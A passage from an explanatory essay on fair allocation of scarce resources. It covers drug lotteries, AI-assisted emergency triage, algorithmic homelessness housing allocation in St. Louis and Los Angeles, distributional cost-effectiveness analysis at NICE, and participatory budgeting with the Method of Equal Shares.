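Only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug. Another 181 declined it, 86 did not answer repeated calls, and others turned out to be ineligible. Three of the 41 Black winners received it, compared with 118 of the 402 white winners. The numbers are small, but the difference is too large to ignore. It arose even though the hospital system had offered free transport, plain-language explanations and clinics near disadvantaged areas.

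White has argued, in *Mitigating Inequities with a Weighted Lottery to Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Medications*, that removing barriers only stops inequalities from growing, so hospitals must also direct more of a drug to the groups that have suffered most. The Evusheld lottery did this for Black patients in the draw but not in the injections given, so a designer who measured equality by the draw alone would have missed the failure. The objective should therefore refer to what people receive, or better still to how many fall ill. The study did not compare deaths, so it can't show whether the weights raised or lowered the number of deaths.

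*Lottery or Triage?* points out that lotteries remain unusual in health care. Most people surveyed about ventilators preferred to save the patient more likely to live. The Pittsburgh drug lotteries were an easier case because the hospital had no reliable way to tell which patients would benefit most, and all the Evusheld patients who lost the first draw were eventually offered a dose.

### AI triage in emergency departments

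Emergency departments have less trouble agreeing on an objective. Triage nurses put the sickest patients first because everyone else will still get treatment later. Equal waiting times would serve almost nobody, since someone with a sprained ankle has good reason to let someone with a heart attack go ahead. Most of the argument is therefore about whether nurses or software can tell who is sickest.

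Triage nurses often misjudge how urgently patients need care. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage* (Sax et al., 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. Nurses put about a third of patients in the wrong category, usually one that was too urgent. They recognised only 66% of the patients who went on to need a life-stabilising treatment. Anyone who objects to an AI tool's mistakes has to compare them with the mistakes nurses already make.

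Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. In four of them, AI models predicted which adults would need critical care or deteriorate, with a pooled AUC of 0.874. In four studies that compared AI with conventional triage on the same patients, AI's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher. The results varied so much between studies that a hospital installing a similar model should expect an AUC between about 0.80 and 0.92.

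A high AUC means that a model ranks patients well, but hospitals also need its risk estimates to be accurate. Suppose a department fast-tracks everyone whose predicted risk is 20% or more, and the model predicts twice the true risk for one group of patients. A patient in that group with a true risk of 12% is fast-tracked, while a patient outside it with a true risk of 18% waits. The model could still have a high overall AUC. Many studies in the review did not properly report whether predicted risks matched actual ones, and few tested their models in other hospitals.

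The choice of cut-off also depends on the tool's objectives. Ashour and El-Banna estimate that, under certain assumptions, AI triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. If the low ends of those ranges go together, and the high ends do too, three or four patients would be moved ahead unnecessarily for each additional critical patient caught, and everyone behind them would wait longer. That is probably a good trade-off, but a supplier who sets the cut-off makes that decision for the hospital, and patients and nurses may not know there was a choice.

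Those results were projected rather than observed, as were the review's findings on equity. The review found no basis for concluding that AI triage improves patients' outcomes. It recommends trials in several hospitals, with separate checks for each group of patients, before departments adopt such tools routinely.

Some emergency departments already use AI in triage. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) describes a study by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses who used an AI tool identified patients needing critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. This is stronger evidence than a test on old records because the nurses were treating real patients and could ignore the tool. The study does not show whether fewer people died or whether every group benefited.

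Predictions are probably less likely to change priorities here than in the homelessness experiment. Nurses already treat the sickest patients first, and predicting the risk of critical illness supports that rule. A tool that instead predicted how much each patient would gain from immediate treatment could lead a department to prioritize those who would benefit most. The UK made that change in liver allocation through a working group, simulations and discussions with stakeholders, but an emergency department could make it with a software update.

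## What housing programmes and public budgets show

Emergency departments can put the sickest patients first because almost everyone else gets treated later, but housing agencies can't promise that everyone else will eventually get a home. Stern (2024) reported in *LA thinks AI could help decide which homeless people get scarce housing* that Los Angeles County needed about four more places in permanent supportive housing for every one available. About 17,000 people were waiting for this housing, which combines a long-term home with services such as mental health care. An agency with such a shortage can house the most vulnerable people first or the people whom housing would help most.

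A community advisory board in Los Angeles spent nearly two years on how to assess people for housing. One member, Reba Stevens, had been homeless for 21 years and wanted some of the housing to go to people who had just lost their homes. She thought early help might have spared her most of those years. Eric Rice, the social work professor who helped lead the project, compared the problem to an emergency room where patients with sprained ankles must wait while doctors treat arterial bleeds, except that here the patients with sprained ankles eventually develop arterial bleeds too.

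The board sympathised with Stevens but concluded that federal rules required it to put the people with the most severe needs first. In December 2025, a Los Angeles City Council committee asked officials whether the rules require this and whether short-term rent subsidies could go to people who had recently become homeless (*Housing and Homelessness Committee Report*, 2025). An agency should establish what the law requires before it tells stakeholders that a question of fairness is settled.

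### Housing the people it would help most

Suppose one place is open in transitional housing and one in a shelter. Household A has a 45% chance of becoming homeless again after the shelter and 35% after transitional housing. Household B is more vulnerable, with chances of 50% and 48%. Giving B the transitional housing place leads to 0.93 expected returns to homelessness, while giving it to A leads to 0.85.

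Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, applied this reasoning to records from St. Louis. (Predictions from the same line of work changed lay people's priorities in the experiment on homeless households described earlier.) They worked in three steps:

1. They fitted a statistical model to 13,940 households, using 35 facts such as age, income and the number of calls to a homelessness hotline.
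2. For each household, they predicted the chance of a return within two years under each service it could have received, including those it did not get. These are counterfactual predictions. The services were emergency shelter, transitional housing, short-term rent support, and prevention, which helps people who are about to lose their homes.
3. For each of 166 weeks, they reassigned the households that had entered that week among the places that had actually been available, so as to minimise the total of the predicted chances.

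The model predicted 2,855 returns among 10,043 households under the original assignments and 2,611 under the new ones, a reduction of 244, or 8.5%. Kube and colleagues report a reduction of 5.57% because they compare the new prediction with the 2,765 households that actually returned.

The new assignments lowered the predicted chance of a return for 35% of households, left it unchanged for 44% and raised it for 21%. The households that gained tended to be needier. They were more often already homeless, had called the hotline more often and had an average income of $872 a month. The households that lost had an average income of $2,009 a month, had more children and were more often still in their own homes. Helping the most vulnerable and preventing the most returns therefore conflicted less than the example of A and B suggests.

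Kube and colleagues also tried limiting harm by requiring that no household's predicted chance of a return rise by more than 5 percentage points above its chance under the original assignment. Predicted returns were then 2,644, so the assignment still avoided 211 of the 244 returns avoided without the limit. The share of households made worse off fell only to 17%, but most of their losses were very small. Even a one-point limit left a modest overall improvement.

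These gains are simulated, and the real ones would probably be smaller. Caseworkers may have chosen services for reasons that aren't in the records. An optimiser that picks the lowest of several uncertain predictions also tends to pick ones that are too low by chance.

### Los Angeles calculated the price of fairness

Agencies can't wait for a week's applicants to accumulate while housing stands empty. In *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023) therefore designed a policy for Los Angeles that assigns each person on arrival to a queue for one type of housing. The policy estimates how much good each type could do for somebody else, then chooses the queue where the person's predicted benefit exceeds that estimate by the most.

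Suppose someone has a 50% chance of staying out of homelessness with basic services, 62% with a short-term rent subsidy and 70% with supportive housing. If the policy subtracts 0, 6 and 20 points from these chances, the scores are 50, 56 and 50, so this person joins the queue for the subsidy, which has the highest score. Someone with chances of 50%, 60% and 75% would score 50, 54 and 55 and join the queue for supportive housing. To meet a fairness rule, the policy adjusts the deductions for different groups.

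Tang and colleagues built the policy from assessments made between 2015 and 2017 and tested it on people assessed in 2018 and 2019. A good outcome meant no recorded return to a shelter, safe haven or street outreach programme within two years.

| Policy | Estimated share with a good outcome |
|---|---|
| No housing for anyone | 54.25% |
| What the agencies actually did | 59.46% |
| Thresholds on the old vulnerability score | 59.80% |
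| New policy, no fairness rule | 62.53% |
| New policy, minority groups at least as likely as white people to get housing | 62.51% |
| New policy, minority groups' outcomes at least as good as white people's | 62.53% |

The new policy would have led to about 500 more people a year leaving homelessness. Requiring fair access to housing lowered the rate of good outcomes by 0.02 percentage points, or two per 10,000 people, and requiring fair outcomes had no measurable effect on it. The effects were small partly because the rules required little change. Outcomes under the agencies' own decisions already met the fair-outcomes rule, and the unrestricted policy nearly met the fair-access rule. In the three districts, by contrast, an even split reduces the 2,400 expected survivors by 150.

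The most vulnerable people also tended to benefit most from housing, so the new policy did not neglect them. The vulnerability score therefore seems to have done poorly more because it measured vulnerability badly than because it put vulnerable people first. Stern reports that the old survey, the VI-SPDAT, was 6% more likely to underrate the risks facing Black clients than those facing white clients. One man scored 6 out of 17, too low for priority, and then 16 when a caseworker put him at ease.

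#### What officials adopted

Los Angeles adopted a better score but held off on the allocation policy. The score came from a three-year project to improve race equity in the assessment, which Rice, Milburn and colleagues (2023) describe in *CESTTRR*. It uses a simple linear formula that gives more weight to answers that predict harms such as emergency room visits, jail and death. By April 2026, the county was training staff to use the resulting 19-item survey, according to LA County HSH's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*. When the agency announced the change, caseworkers still had discretion over who got which home. Improving the score without changing the objective of allocation is easier to defend to the public than changing the objective.

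Policymakers might be more willing to accept AI matching. Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025), in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, interviewed 13 people who influence housing priorities in Los Angeles and showed them results from Tang's method. Only one remained opposed to AI matching, and most wanted people to stay involved. They disagreed about which kind of equality to require. One preferred equal rates of supportive housing across racial groups, because predictions of outcomes might repeat past discrimination. Another objected that not everyone needs supportive housing. A policy is very unlikely to equalise both access and outcomes, so someone has to decide which to equalise.

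Many interviewees distrusted the data, which they called "horrible" and "messy". Agencies often record that they have housed someone but never check how it went, and the predictions depend on that information. One interviewee warned that under pressure, a suggestion becomes a rule. But another said that under the present system, a politician could phone and get a particular person housed, whatever their score. An agency considering a decision aid should compare it with how officials actually make decisions, including how they respond to politicians' requests.

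### Strict priority when supply shrinks

On 11 June 2026, the US housing department announced that it would immediately suspend all its funding to the Los Angeles homelessness system, according to the regional agency, LAHSA. Cuts like this change how a priority rule affects different groups, even if the rule stays the same.

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two kinds of rule. Under strict priority, an agency serves everyone in the highest category before anyone in the next. Under weighted priority, each category gets a fixed share of the places. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply. The high-need category contains 80 people from A and 20 from B, and the low-need category contains the rest. Everyone within a category has the same chance of a place. The weighted rule reserves 70% of places for the high-need category.

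| Places | Strict priority: chances for A and B | A's advantage | Weighted priority: chances for A and B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 88% and 52% | 1.7 times | 87% and 53% | 1.6 times |
| 100 | 80% and 20% | 4 times | 62% and 38% | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 16% and 4% | 4 times | 12.4% and 7.6% | 1.6 times |

Strict priority more than doubles A's relative advantage as supply falls from 140 places to 100. The advantage then stays the same because only the high-need category gets housing. With more categories, the advantage could grow much further, and it would have no limit if nobody from B were in the highest category. The gap in percentage points rises from 36 to 60 and then falls to 12, so an official who watches only that gap might think the cuts had made the system more equal.

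Moon and Guha use shelter figures from a large North American city to show how giving families priority for housing can favour refugee claimants, who are more likely than others to be in families. If families had strict priority over single adults and 5% of people could get housing, refugee claimants would have a 5.5% chance and others a 4.4% chance. The difference is about one person in 100, but it makes the refugee claimants' chance 26% higher. Reserving 70% of the places for families and 30% for single adults reduces the advantage to 13%.

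Which figure matters depends on the question. Officials can use the difference in percentage points to see how many people a rule affects, while Moon and Guha think the ratio is closer to what applicants experience when they compare themselves with others. A large ratio doesn't prove unfairness, because one group may simply have more people in urgent need. With 100 places in the example, weighted priority also leaves 30 high-need people without housing so that 30 low-need people can have it. An agency should therefore recalculate both figures whenever its supply changes and reconsider whether to accept the rule.

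### Putting inequality into a health budget

Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis is a standard method economists use to include equality in health spending decisions. Ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis counts quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. The distributional version also estimates who gains those years and who loses them when the money is taken from other services.

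Asaria, Griffin and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis of health care programmes*, applied the method to England's bowel cancer screening programme, which posts test kits to people aged 60 to 74. In the least deprived areas 61% of people returned the kit, compared with 35% in the most deprived, so the programme improved health but probably widened inequality. They compared two ways to raise the return rate. A basic reminder, sent to everyone, would cost £3.50 per person and raise the rate by 6 percentage points. An enhanced reminder would cost £7 per person and raise it by 12, but would go to only about half the population, in deprived areas and in areas with the most people of South Asian origin.

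| | QALYs gained per million people, after costs | Gap in healthy life expectancy between the healthiest and least healthy fifths |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 10.986 years |
| Screening, no reminder | 40,372 | 11.031 years |
| Screening, targeted reminder | 41,581 | 11.027 years |
| Screening, universal reminder | 42,642 | 11.033 years |

The universal reminder produces 1,061 more QALYs than the targeted one, or about nine hours of healthy life per person. The targeted reminder makes the gap about two days smaller.

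#### How inequality aversion enters the formula

To compare these, the analyst can use the formula that Bovens applies to chances of survival. If h₁ to hₙ are people's healthy life expectancies, the equal level of health that would be just as good is

[(h₁^(1−ε) + … + hₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε)).

The number ε measures aversion to inequality and takes the place of Bovens's α, with ε = α/(1 − α).

The value of ε is easier to judge by the weights it implies. The least healthy fifth of people can expect 62.7 healthy years and the healthiest fifth 73.7. At ε = 1, a small gain for someone in the least healthy fifth counts 1.2 times as much as the same gain for someone in the healthiest fifth. At ε = 8 it counts 3.6 times as much, and at ε = 30 about 127 times.

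The universal reminder ranks first until ε reaches about 8, and the targeted one ranks first above that. Both rank above screening without a reminder and above no screening at any level of inequality aversion, as long as the costs fall equally on everyone. The method therefore avoids the mistake of an aid that ranks options only by the health gap between groups. Such an aid would choose no screening, even though screening improves the health of every group.

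Robson and colleagues (2017) surveyed the public for *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* and found a median ε of about 11, which would favour the targeted reminder. But such surveys have often described much larger changes in inequality than two days, so the figure may not apply here.

Judgments about who bears the cost and which inequalities are unfair matter as much as ε. In their tutorial *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, Asaria, Griffin and Cookson (2016) convert the £72 million cost of standard screening into 3,600 QALYs lost elsewhere in the health service. They divide that loss equally among everyone because they lacked evidence on who would bear it. At ε = 7, standard screening without a reminder would rank first if the least healthy group bore the whole loss, and the targeted reminder would rank first if the healthiest group did. If an official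 regards differences between rich and poor areas as fair, the universal reminder ranks first at every level of ε that the researchers tested.

#### How the NHS's adviser uses it

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments to fund, adopted the method in May 2025. Companies can now submit this kind of analysis with a new medicine. The University of York (2025), whose economists developed the method, reports that a committee can alter the usual limit on what the NHS pays per QALY if the analysis shows a substantial effect on health inequality.

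NICE's *Support document* states that analysts should not apply inequality-aversion weights to quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). The committee sees how a treatment affects different groups and then decides how much those effects matter, without an agreed value for inequality aversion (ε). This keeps the moral judgment with people who can explain it, but two committees could value the same reduction in inequality differently, and the inconsistency would be hard to detect. A committee could reduce that risk by publishing, for each decision, how many QALYs it gave up and how much it reduced inequality in return.

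NICE also tells analysts to assume that all groups take up a treatment equally. This assumption may suit a hospital medicine, but in the screening example, the reminder is targeted because uptake is unequal. NICE (2026) is monitoring how often companies submit this evidence and how committees use it.

### Giving every voter an equal share

Officials or experts set the objective in all these cases. In participatory budgeting, which began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Most cities fund projects in order of votes until the money runs out.

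Suppose 100 residents have £100,000 to spend. Sixty live in the north and 40 in the south, and everybody votes only for local projects.

| Project | Cost | Votes | Most votes first | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle path (north) | £54,000 | 60 | Funded | Funded |
| Playground (north) | £42,000 | 55 | Funded | – |
| Garden (north) | £5,000 | 50 | – | Funded |
| Footbridge (south) | £30,000 | 40 | – | Funded |
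| Benches (south) | £11,000 | 30 | – | Funded |

The usual rule spends £96,000 in the north and nothing in the south. The Method of Equal Shares, which Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2021) set out in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, prevents this by giving each voter control of an equal part of the budget. In the version described here, it works as follows:

1. Divide the budget equally. Each resident controls £1,000.
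2. Find the project with the most votes whose supporters can pay for it together. Sixty people pay £900 each for the cycle path and have £100 left.
3. Repeat with what remains. The playground's 55 supporters have only £5,500 between them, so it fails. The garden's 50 supporters pay £100 each.
4. Continue down the list. Forty southern residents pay £750 each for the footbridge and have £250 left. The 30 who want benches have £7,500, which is not enough.
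5. If money is left over, raise everyone's starting amount a little and run the steps again, stopping before the total cost exceeds the real budget. At £1,117 each, the supporters of the benches can afford them, and the four projects cost exactly £100,000.

Supporters who can't afford an equal contribution to a project pay what they have left, and the others cover the difference. The project's vote count is then reduced to reflect the unequal contributions.

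All 100 residents get something they voted for under Equal Shares, compared with 60 under the usual rule. Equal Shares doesn't guarantee each area the same spending, because residents can vote for projects anywhere.

#### Towns that tried it

Wieliczka in Poland was the first town to use the Method of Equal Shares, allocating a million złoty to environmental projects in 2023. The Polish town of Świecie and the Swiss city of Aarau adopted it the same year. Aarau's residents voted on which of 33 projects to fund from a budget of 50,000 francs. The method funded 17, whereas the usual rule would have funded 7. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras et al., 2025) found that the winning projects in Aarau represented more parts of the city and more of its residents' preferences.

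Voters seem to like the results of proportional methods. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2024), Yang and colleagues asked people to vote on an imaginary city budget and then judge the outcomes, and participants rated Equal Shares as fairer than the usual rule. Pournaras and colleagues found that Aarau's residents also preferred proportional methods and considered them legitimate without needing a technical explanation. This matters for decision aids because people can accept a calculation they couldn't carry out if they understand the principle behind it.

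The method puts large projects at a disadvantage. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (Maharjan and colleagues, 2024) compared the two rules on 345 real votes and found that Equal Shares gained impact in welfare, education and culture but lost it in infrastructure. That loss could be serious for a flood barrier, which is useless when half built.

### AI in public budgeting

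In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) asked language models to choose sets of projects within a budget and compared the choices with the best possible ones. They also tested whether the models could infer what voters wanted from written comments, without seeing any votes. The results were promising but depended on how the researchers worded the task. The wording should matter less if an agency uses a model only to interpret comments and selects projects with a fixed rule such as Equal Shares, which ordinary software can run and anyone can check.

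A more ambitious proposal is to let models vote on behalf of residents who don't take part. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) simulated this in *Generative AI Voting* with models that are now several generations old. The models' votes were biased and inconsistent, particularly on complicated ballots, but this distorted the results less under Equal Shares, a proportional rule, than under majority rules. The finding supports using a proportional rule, but it is only weak support for letting models vote, because predicting a resident's choice is not the same as the resident making it.

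Bowling Green, Kentucky, gave AI a smaller role in 2025. Thousands of residents submitted ideas for the area's next 25 years and voted on each other's ideas, which AI helped sort and summarise. Elected officials still decided what to do with the results. An agency can use AI in this way without replacing anybody's preference, as long as residents can check the summary against the original comments.

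### Applying these results to survival

Most of these budgets do not concern survival. Bowel cancer screening saves lives, but Aarau's residents were choosing community projects, and the housing studies counted returns to homelessness. Under the Los Angeles study's definition, someone who died within two years might count as a success because they never returned to a shelter. An agency that borrows one of these methods for a safety budget must first replace the outcome being measured.

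The limit on harm used in St. Louis also works well for dividing a budget among districts. Suppose Riverside, Midtown and Hilltop currently split their budget evenly, with 2,250 expected survivors out of 3,000. A decision aid could maximise expected survivors without lowering any district's chance of survival by more than 5 percentage points. It would give five sixths of the budget to Riverside and one sixth to Midtown. Expected survivors would rise by 133 to 2,383, compared with a rise of 150 without the limit. The chance of survival would fall from 70% to 65% in Midtown and from 91.7% to 90% in Hilltop.

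This limit may be easier to agree on than a weight for equality, because residents can see the most they could lose. But it protects whatever allocation came before. If Riverside already had the whole budget, the limit would stop Midtown from receiving more than an eighth of it. Kube and colleagues assume for this purpose that the original allocation was fair, and an agency should make sure residents agree that it was.

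Equal Shares is less suited to dividing protection from risk. If everyone in the three districts voted only to protect their own district, and the money could be divided freely, the method would give each district control of a third, producing the even split. The method makes sense for parks and playgrounds because people differ in what they want and are usually the best judges of it. But residents of the three districts all want to survive, and the same money buys far more safety in some places than in others.

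Hilltop's residents could still vote to spend their shares in Riverside. If they did, about 17 more of them would die on average, but about 133 more people in Riverside would live. The allocation would be the same as under a survival floor of 70%. A decision aid could show Hilltop's residents both figures before they vote and leave the choice to them.
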